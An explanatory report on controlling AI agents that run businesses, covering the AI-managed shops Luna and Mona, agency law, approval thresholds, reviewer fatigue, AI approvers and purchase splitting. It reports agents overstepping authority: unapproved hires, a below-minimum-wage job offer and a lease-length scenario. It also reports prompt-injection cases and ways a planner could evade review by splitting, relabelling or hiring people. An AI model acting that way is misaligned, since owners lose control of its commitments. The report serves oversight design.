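Software workers are the easiest staff to control. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes businesses in which a lead agent acts as chief executive and sub-agents handle procurement, customer communications and logistics. A sub-agent's allowance should come out of its parent's budget, but the owner also needs to limit the sub-agent's ability to create further agents. Zhu and Wang's design records whether an agent may pass on its powers, through how many levels, and to how many descendants at once.

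Quarantine works well for a new agent because the broker withholds its network address and credentials, so nobody can send it work until activation. A remote agent's published description of its skills doesn't count as evidence of its powers, for the same reason that a planner's description of a purchase doesn't.

### People hired by AI-run businesses

Some of the clearest cases of AI agents hiring people come from Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by letting them run real businesses. It installed an AI-run vending machine in Anthropic's office in 2025 and had expanded to a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm by spring 2026.

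People handled the San Francisco shop's legal arrangements. The two founders signed the lease, according to Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the lease was for three years and that the company gave Luna, the agent in charge, $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. Luna then chose the stock, commissioned a muralist and hired the staff. One employee told NBC News that he had found the job through Luna's advertisement on Indeed.

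Luna hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs became their employer and gave them guaranteed pay and full legal protections. The company said that nobody's livelihood should depend on an AI's judgment alone. None of these reports mentions a person approving the offers beforehand. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that Luna also tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of system errors. A fixed rule on where staff may live would have caught this, as would almost anyone reviewing the offer.

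Euronews (2026) reported that Mona, an AI agent managing a café in Stockholm, advertised on Indeed and LinkedIn, held phone interviews and hired baristas. Qahwa World's *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager* adds that one barista accepted the job after a 30-minute interview and that Mona signed a three-year electricity contract. The café's website names a company, Vectorview AB, as its operator, according to The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot*. That company is presumably the employer and the electricity customer, since Mona can't legally be either.

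| Commitment | Who chose it | Human approval beforehand | Who took on the obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco lease | Andon Labs | Yes, the founders signed | Andon Labs |
| San Francisco staff | Luna | None reported | Andon Labs |
| San Francisco mural | Luna | None reported | Presumably Andon Labs |
| Stockholm baristas | Mona | None reported | Presumably Vectorview AB |
| Stockholm electricity, three years | Mona | None reported | Presumably Vectorview AB |

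The electricity contract is the most worrying entry because it could easily outlast the café. AP (2026) reported that by May 2026 the café had made more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 of its starting money left.

People had more control over the one dismissal than over the hires. An employee in San Francisco was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna gave warnings and arranged training, but it had lost track of the attendance policy it wrote months earlier. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to look up its rules and assess whether the worker was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. By Stan's account, people started and finished the process, although KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) describes the decision as Luna's.

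This review is hard to reconcile with Andon Labs' stated philosophy. The company's Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, begins, "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage." Yet the company kept a human in the loop when a decision could lead to someone losing a job. Requiring human approval before each job offer would have taken just as little effort, since there were only two full-time hires to approve.

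Luna can also ask people for help. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post under Luna's name, describes Luna making dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asking "the Board" questions when tools break or strategy is unclear. This is useful, but it isn't an approval requirement, because Luna decides when to ask.

Unlike a rented server, human staff can object to bad instructions. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relays how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the baristas pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. But people can also do things a server can't, such as opening a bank account with a passport and giving the planner the password. Zhu and Wang exclude most manipulation of people from their guarantee, so the planner could possibly get around the broker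 by hiring someone.

Hiring freelancers raises the same issue on a smaller scale. If the planner hires through the owner's account on an online marketplace, the owner is probably the customer, and a saved card lets the planner commission work without asking. The owner could let the planner search and negotiate but click the final "hire" button themselves. For a one-off job such as the lamp photographs, a fixed fee and an end date may be enough.

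### Contracts and apparent authority

An AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it, but it can create obligations for its owner. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law most US states have adopted, lets software form contracts on behalf of its users, as Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) explains. *Delegating to Machines*, a legal presentation, adds that such a contract can be valid even if no human was aware of it.

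Whether the owner must honour a contract depends partly on the agent's authority. Actual authority is permission the owner gave. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes that it can be express, as in a written instruction or a setting, or implied, as when a user has repeatedly let an agent do a kind of task without intervening. An owner who lets an agent sign three small contracts without intervening may therefore have given it authority to sign a fourth.

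Apparent authority depends on what the other party reasonably believes. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* distinguishes what a business allows its chatbot to do from what the business leads customers to believe the chatbot can do. If a customer reasonably relies on that belief, the business may have to keep the chatbot's promise even if the promise broke an internal rule.

Suppose the lamp shop's owner tells the planner to sign nothing longer than three months, but also introduces it to a landlord as the shop's manager and lets it use the shop's email address. The planner signs the 12-month storage lease. The owner meant to risk at most $450 but may now owe $1,800, because the landlord had no way to know about the limit. Ham explains in a blog post on agency law that internal restrictions unknown to outsiders don't limit apparent authority. An employer might discipline an employee who did this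 or try to recover the loss from them, but the planner has no money to recover.

The landlord might not win, because apparent authority requires some conduct by the owner, and an email address alone might not be enough. A landlord who knew that the manager was an AI might also have had reason to doubt that it could sign for a year. According to *Delegating to Machines*, courts have yet to decide how far an AI agent's apparent authority extends. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, argues that agency law falls short for AI agents, but that lawyers should adapt it rather than abandon it.

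A court might also set agency law aside and treat the planner as the owner's tool. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, when Air Canada tried to escape responsibility for its chatbot's statements, a tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. Treating the planner as a tool would hardly help the owner, since a contract made using the owner's tool looks much like one the owner made directly.

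The most practical defence is to tell the other party about the limit. Ham notes that an owner can restrict apparent authority by giving third parties actual notice. Software outside the model could add a sentence to the planner's first message to every supplier and landlord, saying that no contract longer than three months is valid without the owner's signature. The sentence should be prominent, because a warning the landlord never reads may not count as actual notice. A payment mandate gives a seller similar notice of the limits on purchases.

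### Identity checks and company registration

Some legal steps already have controls that the owner doesn't have to set up. Banks in most countries must verify a new customer's identity, and payment companies generally do the same. Company registries often require named people. In Britain, for example, the Companies Act 2006 requires every company to have at least one director who is a natural person, so a planner can't register a company there with itself as the only director.

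These gates check that an application is tied to a real person, not that the person approved it. If the planner's files include the owner's passport scan and address, the planner could complete an online form that requires nothing else. A live video check or an in-person visit is much stronger because the owner must take part. Even then, the owner might hold up a passport to the camera without noticing that the application includes a credit line.

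An identity check usually happens only once. If the owner opens a bank account and shares the login, the planner could accept a $5,000 loan offer from the bank with a few clicks. The owner should therefore give the planner a login that can view the account but not borrow, or keep the login and approve payments the planner prepares.

An agent rarely needs a new company if it can act for an existing one. Mona applied for the café's permits, but people had supplied the lease, money and company. An agent acting for an existing company is easier to control, because the owners can withdraw its access without closing the company. A new company with its own bank account would also make aliases harder to trace. The broker might treat the company's servers and workers as somebody else's unless it can see from registry records that the planner controls the company.

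### The photographer, the lease and the company

The table applies Zhu and Wang's six stages to three steps in the lamp shop's plan.

| Stage | Photographer for one afternoon | 12-month storage lease | New company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | A fixed fee, one date and no renewal | The landlord's full draft contract | Name, directors, shareholders and purpose |
| Reserve | The fee | $1,800, or the cost up to the earliest exit | Filing fee and the cost of closing the company |
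| Dispatch | Send the offer | Sign the lease | File the application |
| Quarantine | Withhold shop passwords and customer data | Withhold the door code, but the debt already exists | Withhold the registry login and any bank access |
| Resolve | Read the accepted terms | Too late to avoid the debt | Read the public register |
| Activate | Send the instructions and the lamps | Release the door code | Allow the first contract in the company's name |

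The photographer fits the sequence reasonably well. The owner can't lock a person away, but can withhold everything that would let the photographer do more than take pictures. If the accepted terms include a monthly retainer, though, the owner may already owe the first month. The refund rule also applies, because a photographer who returns the fee after a cancelled session may still have the shop's website password. The owner should change it before treating the job as over.

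Quarantine has no real equivalent for the lease. Withholding the door code stops the planner from using the storage, but the shop owes rent from the moment the lease takes effect. Under Zhu and Wang's rules, a broker can't activate a resource it can't contain, so their design would exclude the lease. The owner can still rent storage by doing the fifth stage before the third, reading the draft and approving its exact text before anyone signs. If the landlord agrees, the contract can also create a quarantine through a clause that makes the lease take effect only when the owner confirms it.

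The company falls between the two. Once the registry accepts the application, the company exists and may have to file annual reports even if it never trades. But the company can do little while the planner has no login, bank account or permission to sign for it. Closing it requires an entry in the register, so the broker shouldn't rely on the planner's report that it has closed. Since registration happens once and the shop can probably trade without it, the simplest control is for the owner to file the application personally.

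## When to ask a person, and how well people decide

The lamp shop's owner can file one company registration personally, but reviewing every step of the plan would take more time than the planner saves. It could also make the reviews worse, because people who answer many requests catch fewer of the bad ones. The owner therefore has to decide which steps the planner should ask about.

### When a review pays for itself

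Let *p* be the chance that a step is bad, *L* the loss if a bad step goes ahead, *c* the chance that the reviewer catches a bad step, and *r* the cost of one review. Without a review, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, the owner pays *r* and still loses *p*(1 − *c*)*L* on average, because the reviewer misses some bad steps. The review pays if

*p* × *L* × *c* > *r*, or equivalently *L* > *r* / (*p* × *c*)

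Suppose a review costs $1 (a minute of the owner's time at $60 an hour), 2% of steps are bad, and the owner catches half of the bad ones. Then 1 / (0.02 × 0.5) = 100, so any step that could lose more than $100 is worth reviewing. Reviewing the $900 stock order saves $9 on average, while reviewing a $40 advertisement saves 40 cents, which is less than the review costs.

Reviewers also refuse good steps. If *f* is the chance of refusing a good step and *D* is what that mistake costs, the condition becomes

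*p* × *L* × *c* > *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *D*

An owner who refuses one good step in ten, at a cost of $10 each time, should raise the threshold from $100 to $198.

### Why the price is a poor guide to the loss

The formula fails for acquisitions if the software uses the price as *L*. The software will then never request a review of a free credit line, because any chance multiplied by zero is zero. If it instead uses the $5,000 that the planner could borrow and lose, a review saves $50 on average. The formula also understates the possible loss from the storage lease if the software counts only the first payment.

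The payments account and the company are harder to assess because no contract states the most they could cost. Estimating that maximum would mean tracing everything the planner might later do with them, which no algorithm can do in general. A reasonable rule is to use the contractual maximum where one exists and to ask a person about every other acquisition. In the lamp shop's plan, this adds only two questions.

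The chance that a step is bad can also depend on earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the request looks fine to anyone who sees only the last step. A bulk-email account also becomes riskier once the planner holds the shop's customer list, so the estimates of *p* and *L* must reflect what the planner already has.

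### Approval fatigue

Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. Careful users could also have approval rates this high, because if 2% of steps were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 98%. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they are willing to refuse when they have something substantial to read.

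A controlled study gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for coding sessions and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, which probably made them less careful than an owner would be. Anthropic also published the study to support its automatic checker, but that bias seems unlikely to explain such a low rate.

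Because of this decline, asking trivial questions makes later reviews less valuable. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the $5,000 credit line is a mistake. At a catch rate of 17%, reviewing it saves $17 on average. If the planner has already asked about 50 routine purchases, the catch rate falls to 5% and the saving to $5. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same point by comparing a system that asks a person to review five actions a day with one that asks for 500 reviews. The second system's routine questions use up attention the person needs for the dangerous action, although most people think that system is safer.

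People also supervise differently as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. That can work for code, which a user can often restore from an earlier version, but it works badly for acquisitions, because a signed lease binds the shop before anyone can interrupt.

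Similar changes appear over months among people who review AI-written code on GitHub, a code-sharing site. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on particular lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation. However, they did not measure the code's quality, and developers updated the AI agents during the study. Better code would deserve more approvals and need fewer comments, so the results fit growing trust as well as growing carelessness.

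Some users give up on reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, automatic approval was on, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information (a few reports had both problems). A prompt to run a setup script, for instance, doesn't show what the script will do.

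*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than a preference. Software that learns from an owner's past approvals which questions to skip could therefore skip some that the owner wants to be asked.

### How well reviewers do with better information

Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. The volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests when they saw a conventional prompt. The rate fell to 43% when they saw the exact details of the call, to 33% when they also saw the user's original instructions and a full log, and to 24% when the same facts were arranged around a summary of the consequences. The last drop could be due to chance, so the clearest benefit came from giving people more information.

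Volunteers who saw the summary also refused more harmless requests (14%, compared with 8% for those with the conventional prompt) and took longer to decide (a median of 33 seconds instead of 16). At $60 an hour, the extra time costs about 28 cents per decision. If 2% of steps are bad and we ignore the extra refusals, the summary is worth the extra time for any step that could lose more than about $46.

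The table shows how the measured catch rates change the review threshold, assuming that 2% of steps are bad and a review costs $1.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Review pays above |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, consequence summary | 76% | $66 |
| The same study, conventional prompt | 45% | $111 |
| Anthropic's testers, early in a session | 17% | $294 |
| Anthropic's testers, overall | 13.6% | $368 |
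| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | $1,000 |

The volunteers probably did better than the testers because half of the requests they reviewed were unsafe and reviewing was their only job. An owner who answers questions between other tasks, and sees one unsafe request in fifty, may perform more like the testers.

Reviewers can also understand a request and still approve something nobody asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. Among the people who reviewed each action separately, 35% accepted $12 of travel insurance and 32% accepted a $25 airport lounge pass, neither of which the task called for.

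Some of these approvals may have been sensible changes of mind rather than mistakes. In the same group, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would want. The study therefore measures how readily people accept actions they didn't request. It still suggests that a planner can expand its task considerably by proposing things that sound useful.

### Standing rules and batches

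An owner can try to reduce the number of prompts by writing rules in advance. Another group in Yan's study set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. Prompts fell from 18 to about 11, but the group blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for people who approved every action. When the insurance and the lounge pass came up for approval, 61% accepted each.

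The comparison isn't entirely random, because Yan assigned some later recruits only to the rule-writing group. It also doesn't explain why writing rules would make people more lenient. But an "ask" rule only postpones the decision, so an owner who doesn't want the planner to borrow should write "never borrow".

Batching puts several requests into one decision. If the owner can check ten $50 purchases together in a minute, a $1 review is worthwhile because the owner could lose $500 on the batch, although it wouldn't be worthwhile for any single purchase. Batching can also reveal a pattern. In a simulation by Parkinson and colleagues, a planted instruction makes a coding agent request access to one private code repository after another. Their system combines the later requests into a single question about 22 private repositories, which looks very odd for a task that involves only summarising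 public issues.

Batching requests delays decisions and reduces the attention each item gets. The lamp supplier may withdraw an offer while the planner is collecting requests, and the owner could overlook a credit line listed with nine boxes of packing tape. The owner should be able to refuse one item without refusing the rest, and acquisitions should probably stay out of batches of ordinary purchases.

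### Approving the whole plan

A plan gives the owner one substantial decision instead of many small ones. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that people read plans more critically than individual requests. The figure doesn't measure how often they catch problems, because users also reject plans over quality and taste. But plans do make some problems easier to see. A 12-month lease looks obviously wrong next to a three-month task, whereas a request to pay $150 for storage doesn't look wrong on its own.

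The drawback is that the owner approves a plan before many of its details exist. The planner might propose renting storage before it has found a landlord or learned the minimum term. For the lamp shop, approving the plan could cover advertising and stock within the cap, and the owner could decide on the account, server, lease and company separately once their terms are known. Four further requests are few enough for the owner to read each one properly.

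### Learning one person's threshold

People disagree about which purchases need confirmation. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, asked 15 annotators to judge 270 invented purchases of clothing and hotel rooms as "don't buy", "confirm first" or "buy automatically". The purchases varied in price, return policy, urgency and how much information the shopper had about the product. Agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so any single rule would suit some people badly.

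Shimizu and colleagues then trained a simple statistical model on each person's own answers. After 30 to 40 answers, it predicted with an accuracy of 0.79 whether the median person would allow an automatic purchase. A model trained on other people's answers generally did worse.

Setting up a personal model takes 30 to 40 questions for each kind of purchase. For the one annotator who judged every case, a model trained on clothing or hotels was right only about 31% of the time in the other category. Mistakes are a bigger problem. When the best personal models predicted that someone would allow an automatic purchase, they were right only 63% to 65% of the time. In the other cases, the person wanted to confirm or refuse the purchase.

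That may be tolerable for a returnable shirt, but not for a contract. An owner will also never open 30 payments accounts, so there would be too few examples to learn from. Personal thresholds work better for small, repeated purchases.

### Limits that tighten as authority accumulates

Parkinson and colleagues propose giving the agent a budget of points for extra permissions. The agent pays for each permission by the minute for as long as it holds it, and the owner gets a question only when the points can't cover a permitted request. The price rises with the power of the permission and with how close the agent is to a forbidden combination. Repeated requests add a surcharge, which multiplies the price by

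*h* = 1 + λ Σ*ⱼ* 2^(−(*t* − *tⱼ*)/*T*)

where *t* is the time of the new request, the *tⱼ* are the times of earlier ones, λ sets the size of the surcharge and *T* is its half-life. With their illustrative λ of 0.25, a request made immediately after four others costs twice the normal price. Half an hour later, half of that surcharge has gone.

In the simulation, the budget holds 600 points and refills at 5 points a minute. The attacked agent's use rises from 3.5 points a minute to 49.3 as it gains access to eight repositories, and it doesn't have enough points for a ninth. An agent that fixes a faulty program by reading the code first and giving up write access early uses 93 points. It would have used 240 if it had asked for both permissions for 20 minutes at the start.

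The simulation illustrates the idea but doesn't test it, and the point values are arbitrary. An attacker could also use up the budget to block legitimate work. The system works only if every permission passes through the component that deducts points for it, which is hard to ensure with an agent that has stored passwords.

The system reduces risk by withdrawing permissions when they expire or the points run out, but it can't undo some acquisitions, such as a signed lease. Parkinson and colleagues recommend forbidding authority whose misuse is irreversible, or requiring approval for each use. The owner would then decide on the lease and the company again.

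### Approval by a second AI

An AI approver doesn't get tired, but it can share the weaknesses of the agent it supervises. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of the office vending-machine business that Anthropic ran with Andon Labs. In that phase, the AI shopkeeper, Claudius, got an AI manager, Seymour Cash, which announced that it had to approve all financial decisions.

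Cash, the manager, refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but granted about eight times as many, or roughly 89% of the total. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The drop in discounts alone would have made Cash look strict, but a refund gives up all the revenue from a sale, rather than only part of it as a discount does.

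Anthropic notes that Claudius and Cash ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee mentioned a 1958 US law that bans onion futures. Claudius also offered someone a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. When an employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire, Claudius replied that the CEO, Cash, would have had to approve it anyway. Given Cash's record, that would not have been much protection. Claudius also had no access to a payment interface, which was a more reliable safeguard because it had to go through a person to buy anything.

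Claude Code's automatic checker, which has a much narrower job, performed better, blocking 89% of the planted commands that the human testers mostly approved. A quick first pass flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of real oversteps. A slower second pass clears nearly all the false alarms but raises the share of missed oversteps to 17%. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software prompts the user.

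Evidence from real use is consistent with this. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic checker. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

In Anthropic's controlled study, having a person check whatever the AI checker approved would have added very little, because the testers refused only six of the 116 planted commands that it let through. If 2% of steps are bad and a review costs $1, reviewing everything the AI checker approved would pay only for steps that could lose more than about $8,800. An owner who sees a few acquisitions a month should do better than testers who were clicking through dozens of prompts.

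Yan's study also included an AI reviewer, which referred all seven unrequested actions to a person. Participants still approved 46% of them, so asking about the right steps is not enough to prevent unrequested actions.

Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, asks what independent evidence remains when one model approves another's work, and recommends several kinds of check for risky changes, such as automated tests and security scans. For the storage lease, the equivalents would be calculating the total rent and looking up the landlord in a public register, neither of which depends on how persuasive the planner is.

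A second model can also supply useful evidence if it answers one narrow question. Shimizu and colleagues had a separate model check whether the product information settled the shopper's stated concern. This check stopped every automatic purchase made on weak evidence, while the buying agent's own assessment would have stopped only 60%. At the most permissive setting, the check led to 181 requests for confirmation, compared with 657 if the agents had asked every time. However, the researchers created the weak cases by removing or contradicting evidence, and problems on real product pages would often be subtler.

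### Official guidance

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends that organizations using AI agents require human approval at significant points, especially for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour. Users may also set their own limits, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount.

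The lamp shop's lease and company would qualify as high-stakes because they could create legal liabilities. A payments account might not fit any of these categories, since it is free and easy to close, so an organization that follows the framework should add acquisitions to its list. The categories cover too many payments, because IMDA gives payments as an example of an irreversible action. Asking the owner about every $10 advertisement would soon exhaust their attention. Elsewhere, IMDA mentions approval only for payments above a set amount, which is more practical.

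IMDA also recommends short, clear requests and suggests that reviewers may do better to edit a plan than just accept or reject it. For risky actions, it suggests requiring a written reason for the decision. If no reviewer is available, the system should refuse by default. The lamp shop might miss a cheap order of stock while the owner is on holiday, but the planner couldn't treat the lack of a reply as approval.

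The framework also addresses automation bias, which MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a ministry announcement, defines as over-trusting a system that has been reliable. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers refuse or change an action and how quickly they answer, since few refusals or very fast answers may mean that people have stopped checking. These measures are easy to collect but ambiguous, because reviewers also have little to refuse when the agent is good. Occasionally planting a fake request that the software never carries out, as Anthropic did, measures the catch rate directly. The owner could then use the measured rate in the threshold formula instead of a guess.

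One of IMDA's case studies describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent. It can read files without approval. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, and permission to run a type of command can be permanent within a project. CodeBuddy can still request approval for a permitted command that looks suspicious. The lamp shop could similarly give standing permission for ordinary stock orders from its regular supplier, but require approval whenever an order includes credit or a long-term commitment.

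## Splitting and relabelling purchases to avoid a threshold

If the lamp shop's owner wants to approve every payment above $500, the planner has to ask about a $900 order of lamps. Splitting it into two $450 orders, each of which complies with the rule, gets the same lamps without a review. Relabelling means describing an acquisition as a kind of step that needs no approval, such as entering a year's storage lease as a delivery charge. Both splitting and relabelling can happen innocently, since the supplier may have only half the lamps in stock, or the landlord may really deliver the goods.

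Splitting and relabelling purchases are much older than AI. IACRC's *Red Flag*, a guide for fraud and corruption investigators, lists manipulated purchasing thresholds among the signs of corruption. In its example, officials raise the limit for contracts awarded without competition from $50,000 to $100,000. Allowing only the owner to change the limit prevents this. Splitting and relabelling are harder to notice because they don't change the limit.

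### Counting contracts just below a threshold

Government contracts are useful for studying threshold avoidance because many governments record the value of each one. Researchers count the contracts just below a threshold and compare that count with the number they would expect if the threshold didn't exist. If they find 180 contracts where they expected 120, the excess is (180 − 120) / 120, or 50%.

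The expected number of contracts near the threshold has to be estimated. One method is to fit a smooth curve to the contracts further from the threshold and use it to predict the number nearby. This can mislead, because people like round numbers and thresholds are usually round. Comparing against the same range of values before the threshold existed avoids that problem, as long as nothing else changed at the same time.

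An excess of contracts just below the threshold is evidence that the threshold affected what buyers did or reported, but it doesn't show how. Buyers may have split contracts, understated the value of contracts or bought less.

### Czech contracts

Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied a Czech reform of July 2006 that let public bodies invite at least five suppliers of their choosing, instead of holding an open auction, if a contract's expected value was below a threshold. For construction, the threshold was 20 million koruna, or about $1 million.

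An earlier version of the study, in Palguta's *Economic Impact of Voting and Procurement Rules* (2016), covers more than 45,000 contracts from 2005 to 2010. It finds 581 more construction contracts in the 750,000 koruna just below the threshold than a smooth curve predicts. It reports this excess as 935%, but that figure divides the extra contracts in three bands of 250,000 koruna by the number expected in one band. The curve predicts roughly 190 contracts across all three, so the excess as defined above is about 310%.

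The researchers prefer the comparison with pre-reform contracts, which gives lower estimates. The table shows both results and the change in the share of contracts going to companies with anonymous owners.

| Type of contract | Extra contracts compared with the curve | Increase in the last band below the threshold after the reform | Change in the share won by anonymous companies |
|---|---|---|---|
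| Construction | 581 | 156% | Up 2.9 percentage points |
| Services | 501 | 182% | Up 1.3 points |
| Goods | 282 | 113% | No significant change |

For construction, the last band understates the effect, probably because round values close to 20 million koruna were already common before the reform. The next two bands down grew by 338% and 234%. The cluster also stayed at 20 million koruna through 2010 even though construction prices changed, so it seems to reflect the rule rather than the cost of a common type of building.

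Much of this probably came from understating the value of purchases, which is closer to relabelling than to splitting. The threshold applied to a value that the agency's own engineers estimated before the bidding, using standard costs that nobody enforced. Suppliers could bid more than the estimate. The value of goods is harder to understate because anyone can look up comparable prices, and goods showed the smallest effect.

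The 1,364 extra contracts made up 11% of the 12,372 that agencies awarded under the lighter procedure after the reform, so most were unaffected. Avoidance also isn't universal. Palguta mentions a study of Italian building contracts that found no clustering.

### US federal contracts

*Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (Carril, 2019) examined US federal contracts from 2006 to 2016, including about 664,000 worth between $50,000 and $300,000. Below a threshold, officials can buy using informal quotations. Above it, they generally have to write an evaluation plan and score formal proposals, and losing bidders may protest.

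The threshold rose from $100,000 to $150,000 at the start of the 2011 fiscal year, and the cluster of contracts moved with it, although during that year there was a cluster at each amount. Contracts for food showed almost no clustering, probably because commercial products have a separate threshold, then $7 million, so $100,000 made little difference to someone buying food.

Carril estimated what would have happened without the change by adjusting the 2006–2010 contract numbers for the trend in contracts below $50,000 and above $300,000, which the threshold should not have affected. By this estimate, the higher threshold led to 4,095 more contracts and $526 million more spending a year, increases of 7.3% and 8.7% within the $50,000 to $300,000 range. The same calculation showed no significant effect in two periods when the threshold did not change.

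The number of contracts rose after the threshold was raised, which is the best evidence against splitting as the main explanation. If officials had been splitting contracts to stay below $100,000, the higher threshold would have let them combine some of the pieces, and the number should have fallen. Offices with a lot of clustering before 2011 also increased their purchases around the threshold more than other offices did, with no matching drop at other values.

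Carril also looked at cases where an office bought from a supplier only once in a year, or bought a type of product only once. The clustering was almost the same in both groups, although splitting would normally produce repeated purchases. These two checks could miss a purchase that someone had both split and relabelled, but it should still show up in the count of all contracts. Carril's other argument, that the rules forbid splitting, is less convincing because such rules would hardly be necessary if nobody split purchases.

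Many American officials therefore seem to have honestly bought less, or given up on a purchase that wasn't worth the paperwork. The lamp-shop planner could do the same by ordering 33 lamps for $495 instead of 60 for $900. This would be a problem only if the shop ran out of lamps. A cluster of payments just under $500 is a good reason to check them, but it doesn't prove that the planner is evading review.

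### Whether avoidance raised costs

The Czech results give some reason to suspect corruption. At the time, Czech companies could issue shares that belonged to whoever held the paper, so an official could secretly own a supplier. In construction, the chance that a contract just below the threshold went to an anonymously owned company roughly tripled after the reform. Just below the threshold, anonymous companies also received higher prices relative to the estimated value than companies with traceable owners. The difference was 8.9 percentage points for construction and 6.3 for services.

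However, those prices are a poor measure of waste. If officials understated a contract's value to get below the threshold, its final price would exceed the estimate even if that price were fair. Palguta accepts that the anonymous companies may have done more valuable work, and the data don't cover quality, later renegotiation or administrative savings. The total cost of avoiding the threshold is therefore unknown.

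In the United States, lighter rules were associated with better contract performance. After the threshold rose, cost overruns on contracts between $100,000 and $150,000 were $2,800 (32%) lower on average, and delays were 5.7 days (7%) shorter. The comparison is imperfect because some of these contracts would not have existed under the old threshold, though Carril argues that this is unlikely to explain most of the improvement. Overruns and delays also measure how smoothly a contract ran rather than the quality of what the government received, although the two were positively correlated in a sample of computing projects.

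Using a model, Carril estimates that complying with the heavier rules costs an average of about $12,800 per contract and that 82% of contracts are handled by officials who share the government's aims. On those estimates, the best threshold would be about $345,000 in 2019 dollars. The actual threshold is now close to this, after a rule issued in August 2025 raised it from $250,000 to $350,000 to account for inflation, according to the law firm Pillsbury. This was the fifth inflation review under a 2004 law, according to the Federal Register (2025).

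The Czech and American results are compatible if the value of strict rules depends on who is buying. Carril cites studies in which discretion improved results in Pakistan and Italy but worsened them in Hungary. A VoxEU column on Italy suggests that getting around very strict rules might improve quality but also allow more abuse. An owner should therefore set a low threshold for a planner with no track record, and could raise it later. But if approvals are slow, a low threshold gives a planner with a deadline a reason to keep its purchases small.

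### Bans and combined totals

The U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts* bans officials from splitting a purchase above the threshold so that they can use the simpler procedure. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 13* (2026) repeats the ban and extends it to the lower threshold for very small purchases, which is now $15,000. The rewritten text in *FAR Overhaul* keeps the main ban. The wording may change again, because the proposals that the law firm Wiley analyses in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* cover Part 13.

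Both versions of the regulation forbid dividing a need "merely" to qualify for the simpler procedure, so officials can still place two orders for a good reason. This is fair to a buyer whose supplier has run out of stock, but it makes the ban depend on motive. An auditor can investigate motive by interviewing an official and reading the correspondence, but approval software can't reliably determine why an AI planner placed two orders, and the planner's own explanation is weak evidence.

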